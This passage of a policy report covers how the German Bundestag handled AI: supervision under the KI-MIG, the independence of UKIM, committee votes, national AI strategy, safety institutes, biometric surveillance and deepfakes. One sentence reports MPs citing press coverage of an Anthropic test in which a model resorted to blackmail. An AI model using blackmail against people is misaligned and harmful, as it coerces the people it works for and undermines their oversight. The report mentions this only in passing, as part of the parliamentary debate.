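| CV-screening tool at a bank | Bundesnetzagentur | Recruitment has no direct link to a regulated financial activity |
| Credit score at a bank | BaFin, the federal financial supervisor | Direct link to lending |
| Face recognition used by the Federal Police | UKIM, the independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur | Sensitive use by a federal body |
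| Face recognition used by a Land's police | Authority chosen by that Land | The rule for Land bodies takes precedence over UKIM |
| School admissions system run by a Land authority | Authority chosen by that Land | Land body |

The Bundesrat had asked for BaFin to supervise all AI in banks, to avoid disputes over what counts as a direct link. The Bundesregierung thought most cases would be clear and didn't want financial supervisors to need expertise in recruitment. A bank may therefore deal with two authorities, and the maker of a CV-screening tool may deal with more if it sells to companies and to several Länder.

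Existing product authorities supervise AI in products such as toys and medical devices. Bodies chosen by the Länder supervise media companies' use of AI for journalism and advertising. The Bundesnetzagentur needs the finance ministry's agreement before it can take enforcement action against federal tax authorities. If the two can't agree in time, the case passes to the ministry, which then supervises its own administration.

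A coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur advises the other authorities and tries to get them to interpret the Act the same way. The agency also runs a central complaints office, which forwards complaints to the responsible authority and tells complainants where their case has gone. Complainants therefore don't have to find the right office themselves, but the arrangement falls short of Ehrig's proposal because they then have to deal with a different authority.

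The Bundesnetzagentur must also run at least one regulatory sandbox, where the data protection authorities assess data protection questions. Research institutions, universities and their spin-offs can get priority access, as smaller companies do under the AI Act. Providers who want to test a high-risk system in real conditions outside a sandbox must submit a plan. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved.

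The AI Act itself sets the highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices. The KI-MIG adds fines of up to €50,000 for other breaches, such as failing to explain a high-risk system's role in a decision to the person affected. Authorities can't fine public bodies. They can order a public body to correct a system, but must first let the body that oversees it comment. They can skip this step in urgent cases, except when the order is to a police force.

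### Is UKIM independent enough?

UKIM supervises high-risk AI used for policing, migration, justice and elections, except when Land bodies use it. UKIM's three members are the president and vice-presidents of the Bundesnetzagentur. The law forbids them to seek or take instructions, and staff working for UKIM answer only to its members. UKIM doesn't review whether officials were right to order the use of face recognition in a particular case.

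Hamburg and its data protection commissioner argued that this arrangement breaches Article 74(8). The article refers to authorities "designated" under the EU directive on data protection in policing, and the commissioner took this to mean those that already supervise the police under the directive. In some countries these supervisors are not data protection authorities, which would explain why the article mentions other bodies. The government read the article as allowing a new body that meets the directive's conditions.

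Even on the government's reading, UKIM has to be independent in practice. Hamburg objected that it has no legal personality of its own and depends on the Bundesnetzagentur for staff and money. Fetic had recommended a separate budget in 2024 for the same reason. Hamburg also doubted that UKIM's members had the required expertise in data protection. The ministry defended UKIM by arguing that data protection authorities lacked experience with product regulation, but this concerns who would do the job well and doesn't settle what Article 74(8) permits.

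In March 2026 the Bundesrat warned that the Commission might take Germany to court over UKIM. The government replied that it had examined the question thoroughly and that UKIM met the conditions, but it gave little reasoning. The ban on instructions is a real safeguard, but the people who run UKIM also run a federal agency. Hamburg's objection about resources therefore seems stronger than its argument about the word "designated".

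### What the committee changed

On 10 June 2026 the committee adopted a set of amendments from CDU/CSU and SPD. These were the main ones:

- The government must review the supervisory structure after 18 months and again after three years, and report to the Bundestag both times. It had already planned a review after three years.
- The coordination centre can set up a federal-Länder committee on AI, where authorities compare real cases. Its conclusions bind nobody.
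- The centre can offer training and recommend test methods on its own initiative. Previously it would mostly have waited for requests.
- The Bundesnetzagentur keeps a non-public register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, such as energy and water supply. The AI Act requires a national register, which the government's bill had left out. Public bodies of the Länder don't have to register.

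The committee also made the Bundesnetzagentur responsible for AI used by insurance and mortgage brokers, among others. The committee wrote into the law that the complaints system must be easy to use and accessible to people with disabilities, which the government had mentioned only in its explanatory notes. Ehrig had asked for something similar in 2024, though the vzbv may also have raised it in 2026.

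In a separate resolution, the committee pledged to consult experts from administration, business, civil society and research twice a year. It also asked the Bundesnetzagentur to develop ways to measure how useful the agency's advice is.

The register filled a gap, and the early review gives the Bundestag a date on which to ask questions. The second review is due in mid-2029, after the next regular election, so the present committee can expect to see only the first. But the amendments left unchanged the government's rules on UKIM's membership and on supervision of Land bodies, which were the main points of dispute.

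### The votes of June 2026

| Parliamentary group | Amended bill | Coalition's amendments | Coalition's resolution | Greens' motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | For | For | For | Against |
| SPD | For | For | For | Against |
| AfD | Against | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Greens | Against | Abstained | Abstained | For |
| The Left | Abstained | For | Against | For |

The CDU/CSU said the bill used existing structures rather than creating new bureaucracy. The AfD said it did create new bureaucracy, with 43 new posts at the Bundesnetzagentur and an extra cost of €49 million a year. It also complained that six federal authorities and 16 Land authorities would share responsibility. If the AfD's cost figure rests on the government's estimates, about two-thirds of the cost falls on the Länder. The AfD could fairly cite the Bundesrat, which also criticised the fragmentation. But EU law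 requires Germany to have supervisors, so rejecting the bill would not have avoided the expense for long.

The Greens objected that the government had presented its bill far too late and that the amendments, introduced at short notice, took up too little of the experts' advice. Their motion had 21 points. It called for:

- more staff for the Bundesnetzagentur and a more independent UKIM;
- binding guidelines from the data protection authorities on how to assess data protection risks;
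- an AI advisory council with its own office and budget;
- deadlines for handling complaints;
- a public register of AI used by the federal administration.

Other points went beyond supervision, including a ban on biometric identification in public spaces.

The Left welcomed the new authorities as overdue but thought UKIM probably did not meet the AI Act's independence requirement, because the same people ran both UKIM and the Bundesnetzagentur. It supported the amendments because they gave civil society a role in the reviews.

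The SPD answered some of these criticisms, saying that the twice-yearly consultations would involve civil society and researchers, and that the federal-Länder committee dealt with problems that authorities and companies had found when they tried out the new rules. The consultations are a modest substitute for the Greens' advisory council, which would have had staff and rights to information. The Bundestag records no reply from the coalition in committee to the Left's doubts about UKIM.

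The full Bundestag passed the bill on 11 June in the form the committee had recommended. Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) called this good news for companies, which would finally know who was responsible for what. The Bundesrat had criticised the bill earlier, but on 10 July it decided not to ask for negotiations in the mediation committee.

### Since July 2026

The law took effect on 29 July. The Bundesnetzagentur had opened an AI Act advice desk for companies a year earlier, before it had powers to enforce the Act. UKIM must send the Bundestag its first annual report by 31 March 2027.

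*Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* (Moraht, 2026) reported in late August that the government planned no further posts for the part of the Bundesnetzagentur that deals with digital services and platforms, although it had far fewer staff than it was estimated to need. The agency now enforces the Digital Services Act, the AI Act and the Data Act, and was about to take on rules for political advertising. A staff shortage would especially affect the supervision of AI tests in real conditions, which can go ahead if no one responds in time.

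In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to digital laws that would postpone the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. The duties for AI in regulated products would move from August 2027 to August 2028 at the latest. By the time the committee voted in June, the Council had approved a revised text in principle, and the EU aimed to finish the procedure before 2 August. The committee had already adapted the bill to the planned changes for machinery and for tests in real conditions.

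The delay would also affect the first review of the German law, which is due by the end of January 2028. If the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, the government will have less than two months of enforcing them to report on.

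## The national AI strategy and AI questions decided mainly outside the committee

The Digital Committee had the lead on the KI-MIG, but other committees handled some of the most disputed AI questions. The research committee dealt with AI funding, the interior committee with police use of face recognition, and the legal affairs committee with deepfakes. On these subjects the Digital Committee could at most advise and question ministers, though some of its members also sat on the committee in charge.

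### Five plans since 2018

The federal cabinet adopted Germany's first AI strategy in November 2018 under the slogan "AI made in Germany". Two years later, shortly after the Enquete Commission had reported, the cabinet updated it and added €2 billion from its pandemic stimulus package. Three more plans followed under two later governments:

| Date | Plan | Responsible | Main promises |
|---|---|---|---|
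| November 2018 | AI strategy | Research, economy and labour ministries | About €3 billion by 2025; 100 additional AI professorships |
| December 2020 | Update of the strategy | The same three ministries | €5 billion by 2025 |
| August 2022 | Digital Strategy | Digital and transport ministry, with projects from the other ministries | 18 "lighthouse projects" across digital policy |
| November 2023 | AI Action Plan | Research ministry | More than €1.6 billion over the legislative term |
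| July 2025 | High-Tech Agenda | Research ministry | A tenth of economic output based on AI by 2030 |

These sums can't simply be added together, because the €5 billion covered several ministries, while the €1.6 billion covered only the research ministry and overlapped in time with the earlier promise. The totals are also a poor guide to how much Germany spent, because they mix old programmes with new ones and a ministry may commit money to a project years before paying it out.

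The professorships are easier to count. In 2022 the research ministry announced that it had reached its target of 100. That is a success, though the number doesn't show how many of the new professors came from abroad and how many moved from another German university. The 2030 goal will be much harder to check because it first requires a definition of when a factory's output is "based on AI".

The strategy produced a roadmap for AI standards, which the German standards bodies DIN and DKE drew up for the economy ministry. The second edition, from December 2022, lists 116 areas where experts thought standards were missing or needed work. Standards matter for the AI Act because companies that follow the EU's official ones are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The roadmap only identifies the gaps, and the European standards bodies fell behind schedule in filling them. This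 was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing to delay the duties for high-risk AI systems.

### The research committee's hearing

On 15 May 2024, the day of the Digital Committee's hearing on AI supervision, the research committee held a hearing on AI funding. It concerned a CDU/CSU motion to strengthen AI as a key technology. The research committee had the lead, and the Digital Committee was one of five advisory committees, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 71. Sitzung* (2024).

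Kai Gehring, the Green chair, opened by saying that Germany had greatly expanded its investment since 2018 and had updated its AI strategy in recent months. Jörg Bienert, president of the KI Bundesverband, contradicted him, saying the government had cut digital budgets, scattered money over many small projects and produced no update that covered all the ministries. Gehring was probably thinking of the Action Plan. If so, both had a point, since the plan was recent but came from one ministry.

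Bienert wanted the state to build data centres and open-source models as shared infrastructure, like motorways, and to buy more from AI start-ups. Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the start-up association, who spoke at both hearings that day, said Germany should play to win and not just act as referee. She reported that founders had started 341 AI companies in Germany in 2023, two-thirds more than the year before. She was more worried about established companies, which by her account invested only about half as much in AI as American ones. She proposed vouchers to help small and medium-sized businesses pay for work with AI start-ups.

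The most detailed discussion was about computing power. The CDU/CSU wanted to use the supercomputers at research institutions to develop AI models and to give companies access to them. Boris Hollas, a computer scientist from Dresden, said this could work for medium-sized models, but that training a large language model would occupy the machines for weeks and keep doctoral students from continuing their work. He recommended buying a separate computer designed for AI. He also doubted that research institutions could give companies the services they needed, and said electricity for such a machine would cost a third less in Norway.

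Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt agreed that AI models shouldn't have to compete with weather models for computing time. With help from the research ministry, his centre had built a machine with about 700 graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models. He said that Meta had 10,000 and that others were spending billions, compared with about €30 million. Kersting wanted a national strategy for AI computing and thought that ordinary research grants took too long to approve. He disclosed that he was an investor in Aleph Alpha, which would have been an obvious candidate to use such infrastructure.

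Germany has since gained much more computing power. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich that opened in September 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. But it serves climate researchers and other scientists as well as AI developers, so it is partly the kind of shared machine Hollas and Kersting had advised against. In their 2025 coalition agreement, the CDU/CSU and SPD promised a further programme of 100,000 graphics processors and said they wanted to attract to Germany at least one of the EU's planned "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models.

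The Digital Committee had no formal control over any of this, but five of the research committee's seven rapporteurs, the members who prepare its report, had been full or deputy members of the Digital Committee six months earlier. One was Anna Christmann, who also held her post at the economy ministry and so had to assess criticism of a government she worked for. Another was Thomas Jarzombek, the CDU/CSU's rapporteur. His party's election win did more to get it a computing programme than bringing a motion had, and a year later he became a junior minister in the new digital ministry.

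The debate over AI strategy has continued since the 2025 plans. On 12 June 2026, the day after passing the KI-MIG, the Bundestag spent an hour debating AI on the basis of an AfD motion for a national push to reach "the digital top of the world" (Hausding, 2026, *Anträge zur Künstlichen Intelligenz werden beraten*). That same month, the US government placed Anthropic's newest models under export controls and foreign users lost access, according to the Bundestag motion *Europa zum KI-Standort machen*. Its sponsors called this a wake-up call for Europe. The loss of access was a stronger argument for European models than the figures Reinhard Brandl of the CSU gave the Digital Committee in 2023, when he said that 73% of large models were in the US and 15% came from China.

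### Bletchley and the question of a safety institute

In November 2023 the British government invited 28 countries to Bletchley Park to discuss the risks of the most capable AI models. Digital Minister Volker Wissing and Economy Minister Robert Habeck represented Germany. Two weeks later, their ministries reported to the Digital Committee (Bundestag, *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung*, 2023).

Many of the questions were about whether the summit had focused on the right dangers. Parsa Marvi of the SPD cited criticism from civil society groups that the final declaration dealt mainly with distant risks. Christmann replied that the effects of existing models needed close attention too. Maximilian Mordhorst of the FDP asked how much time the summit had spent on AI's opportunities. Benjamin Brake of the digital ministry said Germany had lobbied for a session on them, held on the second day, but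 admitted that the summit had focused mainly on risk.

Tabea Rößner asked about open-source models. Daniela Brönstrup, an economy ministry official who had been at the summit, said Habeck had raised the subject there because openness could also make a model easier to misuse. She said the scientists present had disagreed sharply. Members also asked how Germany had dealt with China. Daniela Kluckert, a junior minister, said there had been no bilateral talks and that the EU had negotiated the declaration for its member states.

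Barbara Benkstein of the AfD asked whether Germany would set up a counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the US had just announced, or whether an existing body could do the work. Kluckert said the government had no further information about the foreign institutes and was not planning a German counterpart. She didn't say which German body might do similar work, and no one followed up. The committee took note of the report.

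The question mattered because a safety institute can test powerful models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before their release, and advise a government that would otherwise depend on what developers tell it. Germany nominated Antonio Krüger of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) to the international expert panel chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 it joined a declaration supporting cooperation between safety institutes. When an international network of institutes began work that November, the EU was a member, but Germany had no institute of its own to take part.

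The Paris summit of February 2025 was closer to what Wissing's officials had wanted, with more attention to the economy and access to AI. Germany signed the final statement, but the US and Britain refused. France had just founded a national institute by linking existing agencies and research centres. Germany could copy this model fairly cheaply, since the BSI already works on the security of language models and the DFKI has researchers. The case against a German institute is that the European Commission now supervises the most powerful models under the AI Act, and specialists are scarce. But the Commission's work doesn't automatically give German ministries their own expertise when a new model threatens hospitals or power companies. The KI-MIG doesn't create such an institute, and its coordination centre is meant to help authorities apply the AI Act.

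Members of the next Bundestag raised the dangers again in a written question that the digital ministry answered in July 2025. They cited press reports, including one about an Anthropic test in which a model resorted to blackmail. They warned of considerable strain on existing legal, ethical and security rules, and said AI systems without proper regulation could harm fundamental rights.

### The debates of autumn 2026

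On 25 September 2026 the Greens used an *Aktuelle Stunde*, a debate on a topical subject that ends without a vote, to bring AI regulation before the full Bundestag. Speakers from several parliamentary groups thanked them for it, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). The news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026) that members of different groups called for more safety and greater independence in AI.

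Members can easily support both domestic AI and AI safety in a debate without a vote, but the two demands lead to different policies. A German model trained in Jülich would protect companies from American export controls, but it would not be safer because it was German. Money spent on computing centres is also unavailable for testing.

More initiatives followed within weeks. The research committee put on its programme the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks largely on their own (Bundestag, *Fachgespräch*, 2026). In October the AfD sent the government questions about Anthropic's Mythos model and its ability to find weaknesses in software quickly (Bundestag, *AfD fragt nach Risiken und Grenzen großer KI-Sprachmodelle*, 2026). The Greens then introduced a motion asking the government to strengthen state oversight and push for binding safety requirements for powerful and increasingly autonomous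 systems (Bundestag, *Grüne fordern strengere Sicherheitsvorgaben für KI*, 2026).

The chamber scheduled a 30-minute first debate on the motion for 13 November, after which the motion was to go to committee (Hausding, 2026, *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz*). The referral gives members a text to examine in detail, which they didn't have after the September debate. But the coalition can vote the motion down, as it did with the Greens' 21-point motion on the KI-MIG. The Digital Committee could also use the twice-yearly expert talks promised in the Bundestag's resolution of June 2026 to ask who in Germany can test a frontier model.

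### Biometric surveillance

In their 2021 coalition agreement, the SPD, Greens and FDP rejected biometric surveillance and wanted European law to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces. By the time the government explained its negotiating position to the Digital Committee in November 2023, it was seeking a ban only on real-time recognition and wanted to let police identify people in recordings afterwards.

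Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left asked whether "afterwards" began a minute later, half an hour later or the next day. Malte Büttner of the justice ministry said real time ended when the recording was complete. Domscheit-Berg replied that "afterwards" would then begin a second later. Büttner said police couldn't avoid the ban by treating every frame as a finished recording, and that the important difference was between identifying everyone in a crowd and looking for one person in a particular investigation.

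Armand Zorn of the SPD, a member of the governing coalition, said the exchange had made him suspicious and dropped the questions he had prepared. He asked whether police would need a judge's order and whether there would be a technical distinction between the two methods. Büttner said the regulation's recitals, its explanatory introduction, would clarify the term. Zorn told him he hadn't answered the question. Christmann then repeated that the government wanted a clear distinction but did not mention judges.

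Domscheit-Berg raised a good objection. She described police storing video of every demonstration and market square, then checking it against a database of wanted offenders the next day. A rule based only on timing doesn't prevent such a search, which would have a specific purpose but would still scan the faces of everyone who had been there.

The final AI Act partly addresses both members' concerns. It bans real-time identification by police in public spaces, except to search for certain victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Member states must pass a law before their police can use these exceptions, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. "Real time" includes short delays, so police can't avoid the ban by waiting briefly, but the Act sets no exact limit.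 Later identification counts as high-risk. It generally needs approval from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours, and police may not use it in an untargeted way. The negotiators in Brussels therefore provided part of the safeguard Zorn had asked about.

In autumn 2024, after a knife attack in Solingen killed three people, the same coalition proposed a security package that would have allowed federal police to compare a suspect's face with pictures on the public internet. The interior committee led on the package and held the hearing. The Bundestag passed it on 18 October, but the same day the Bundesrat refused consent to the part with the new search powers because Länder led by the CDU and CSU thought it didn't go far enough. The coalition collapsed less than three weeks later. The CDU/CSU and SPD took up the idea in their 2025 coalition agreement, and that summer the interior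 ministry drafted new police bills that also allowed automated analysis of police data.

Supporters can point to the case of Daniela Klette, an alleged former member of the Red Army Faction terrorist group. After she had spent decades in hiding, journalists found pictures of her online using a commercial face search engine. Police arrested her in February 2024, although they said a tip from the public had led them to her. It seems odd to deny detectives a tool that anyone can pay to use, at least in murder or terrorism cases and with a judge's approval.

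A face search engine works quickly because someone has already collected and indexed millions of faces, which the AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping is meant to prevent. Opponents, including AlgorithmWatch, argue that police could therefore hardly use these powers without breaking EU law or relying on a company that does. Even good safeguards for individual searches don't solve this problem, so supporters would have to explain how police could search the internet without such a database.

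The weakness of live recognition is instead its false alarms. In a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018, the systems recognised about 80% of the volunteers they were looking for and wrongly flagged about 0.1% of other people. At a station with 100,000 passengers a day, that would mean about 100 false alarms a day. If only two or three wanted people pass through, nearly everyone the police stop will be innocent. Newer systems make fewer mistakes, but greater accuracy also makes it easier to follow people who have done nothing wrong.

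Before the AI Act was finished, the Digital Committee exposed how vague the government's position was. It had no comparable role on the police bills.

### Deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic but artificial picture, video or sound recording of a person. Under the AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to make one must disclose that it is artificial, with lighter rules for art and satire. Providers of the software must also mark its output so that other programs can detect it. These rules help when the danger is deception, as in an election campaign, but they do little for someone whose face appears in a fake pornographic video, since a label doesn't undo the humiliation. The duty to disclose also doesn't apply to people acting privately, such as a former partner or a classmate.

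In July 2024 the Bundesrat adopted a bill, originally from Bavaria, to close this gap with a new section 201b of the Criminal Code. Anyone who violated a person's rights by showing a realistic deepfake of them to someone else would have faced up to two years in prison. The maximum would have risen to five years if the offender made the deepfake public or if it concerned the most private parts of life, including sexuality. The bill made exceptions for purposes such as art, research and reporting. It lapsed with the end of the 20th Bundestag, and the Bundesrat introduced it again in July 2025.

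In 2024, the government doubted that Germany needed a new deepfake offence, because existing laws already covered many cases, including defamation and the distribution of damaging pictures. Victims might reply that they shouldn't have to search several laws for one that fits. A single offence would be easier for them and the police to understand. The more serious problem is that the Bundesrat's bill also covers non-sexual fakes, so a crude political joke could lead to an investigation before a prosecutor decides that it counts as art. Yet the bill applies only if the offender shows the deepfake to someone else, so it leaves out people who make sexual images and keep them.

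In January 2026, the justice ministry announced plans for a law against digital violence that would also cover manipulated images, after users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had produced sexualised pictures of real women. An EU directive already requires Germany and other member states to make it a crime by June 2027 to publish sexual deepfakes without consent if this is likely to cause serious harm. Member states are free to punish private production as well.

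The legal affairs committee leads on changes to the Criminal Code, so the Digital Committee has a better chance of influencing rules for the software itself. Its clearest contribution came in its 2023 hearing on generative AI, when SPD members asked about labels for AI content, the part of the problem that the AI Act later regulated. At a briefing by the Science Media Center, a service for journalists, one expert named Grok and "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in photographs, as a central issue for the Digital Omnibus. A ban on such tools in the AI Act could stop a company from offering them, whereas the proposed section 201b of the Criminal Code would apply only after someone had shared a picture.
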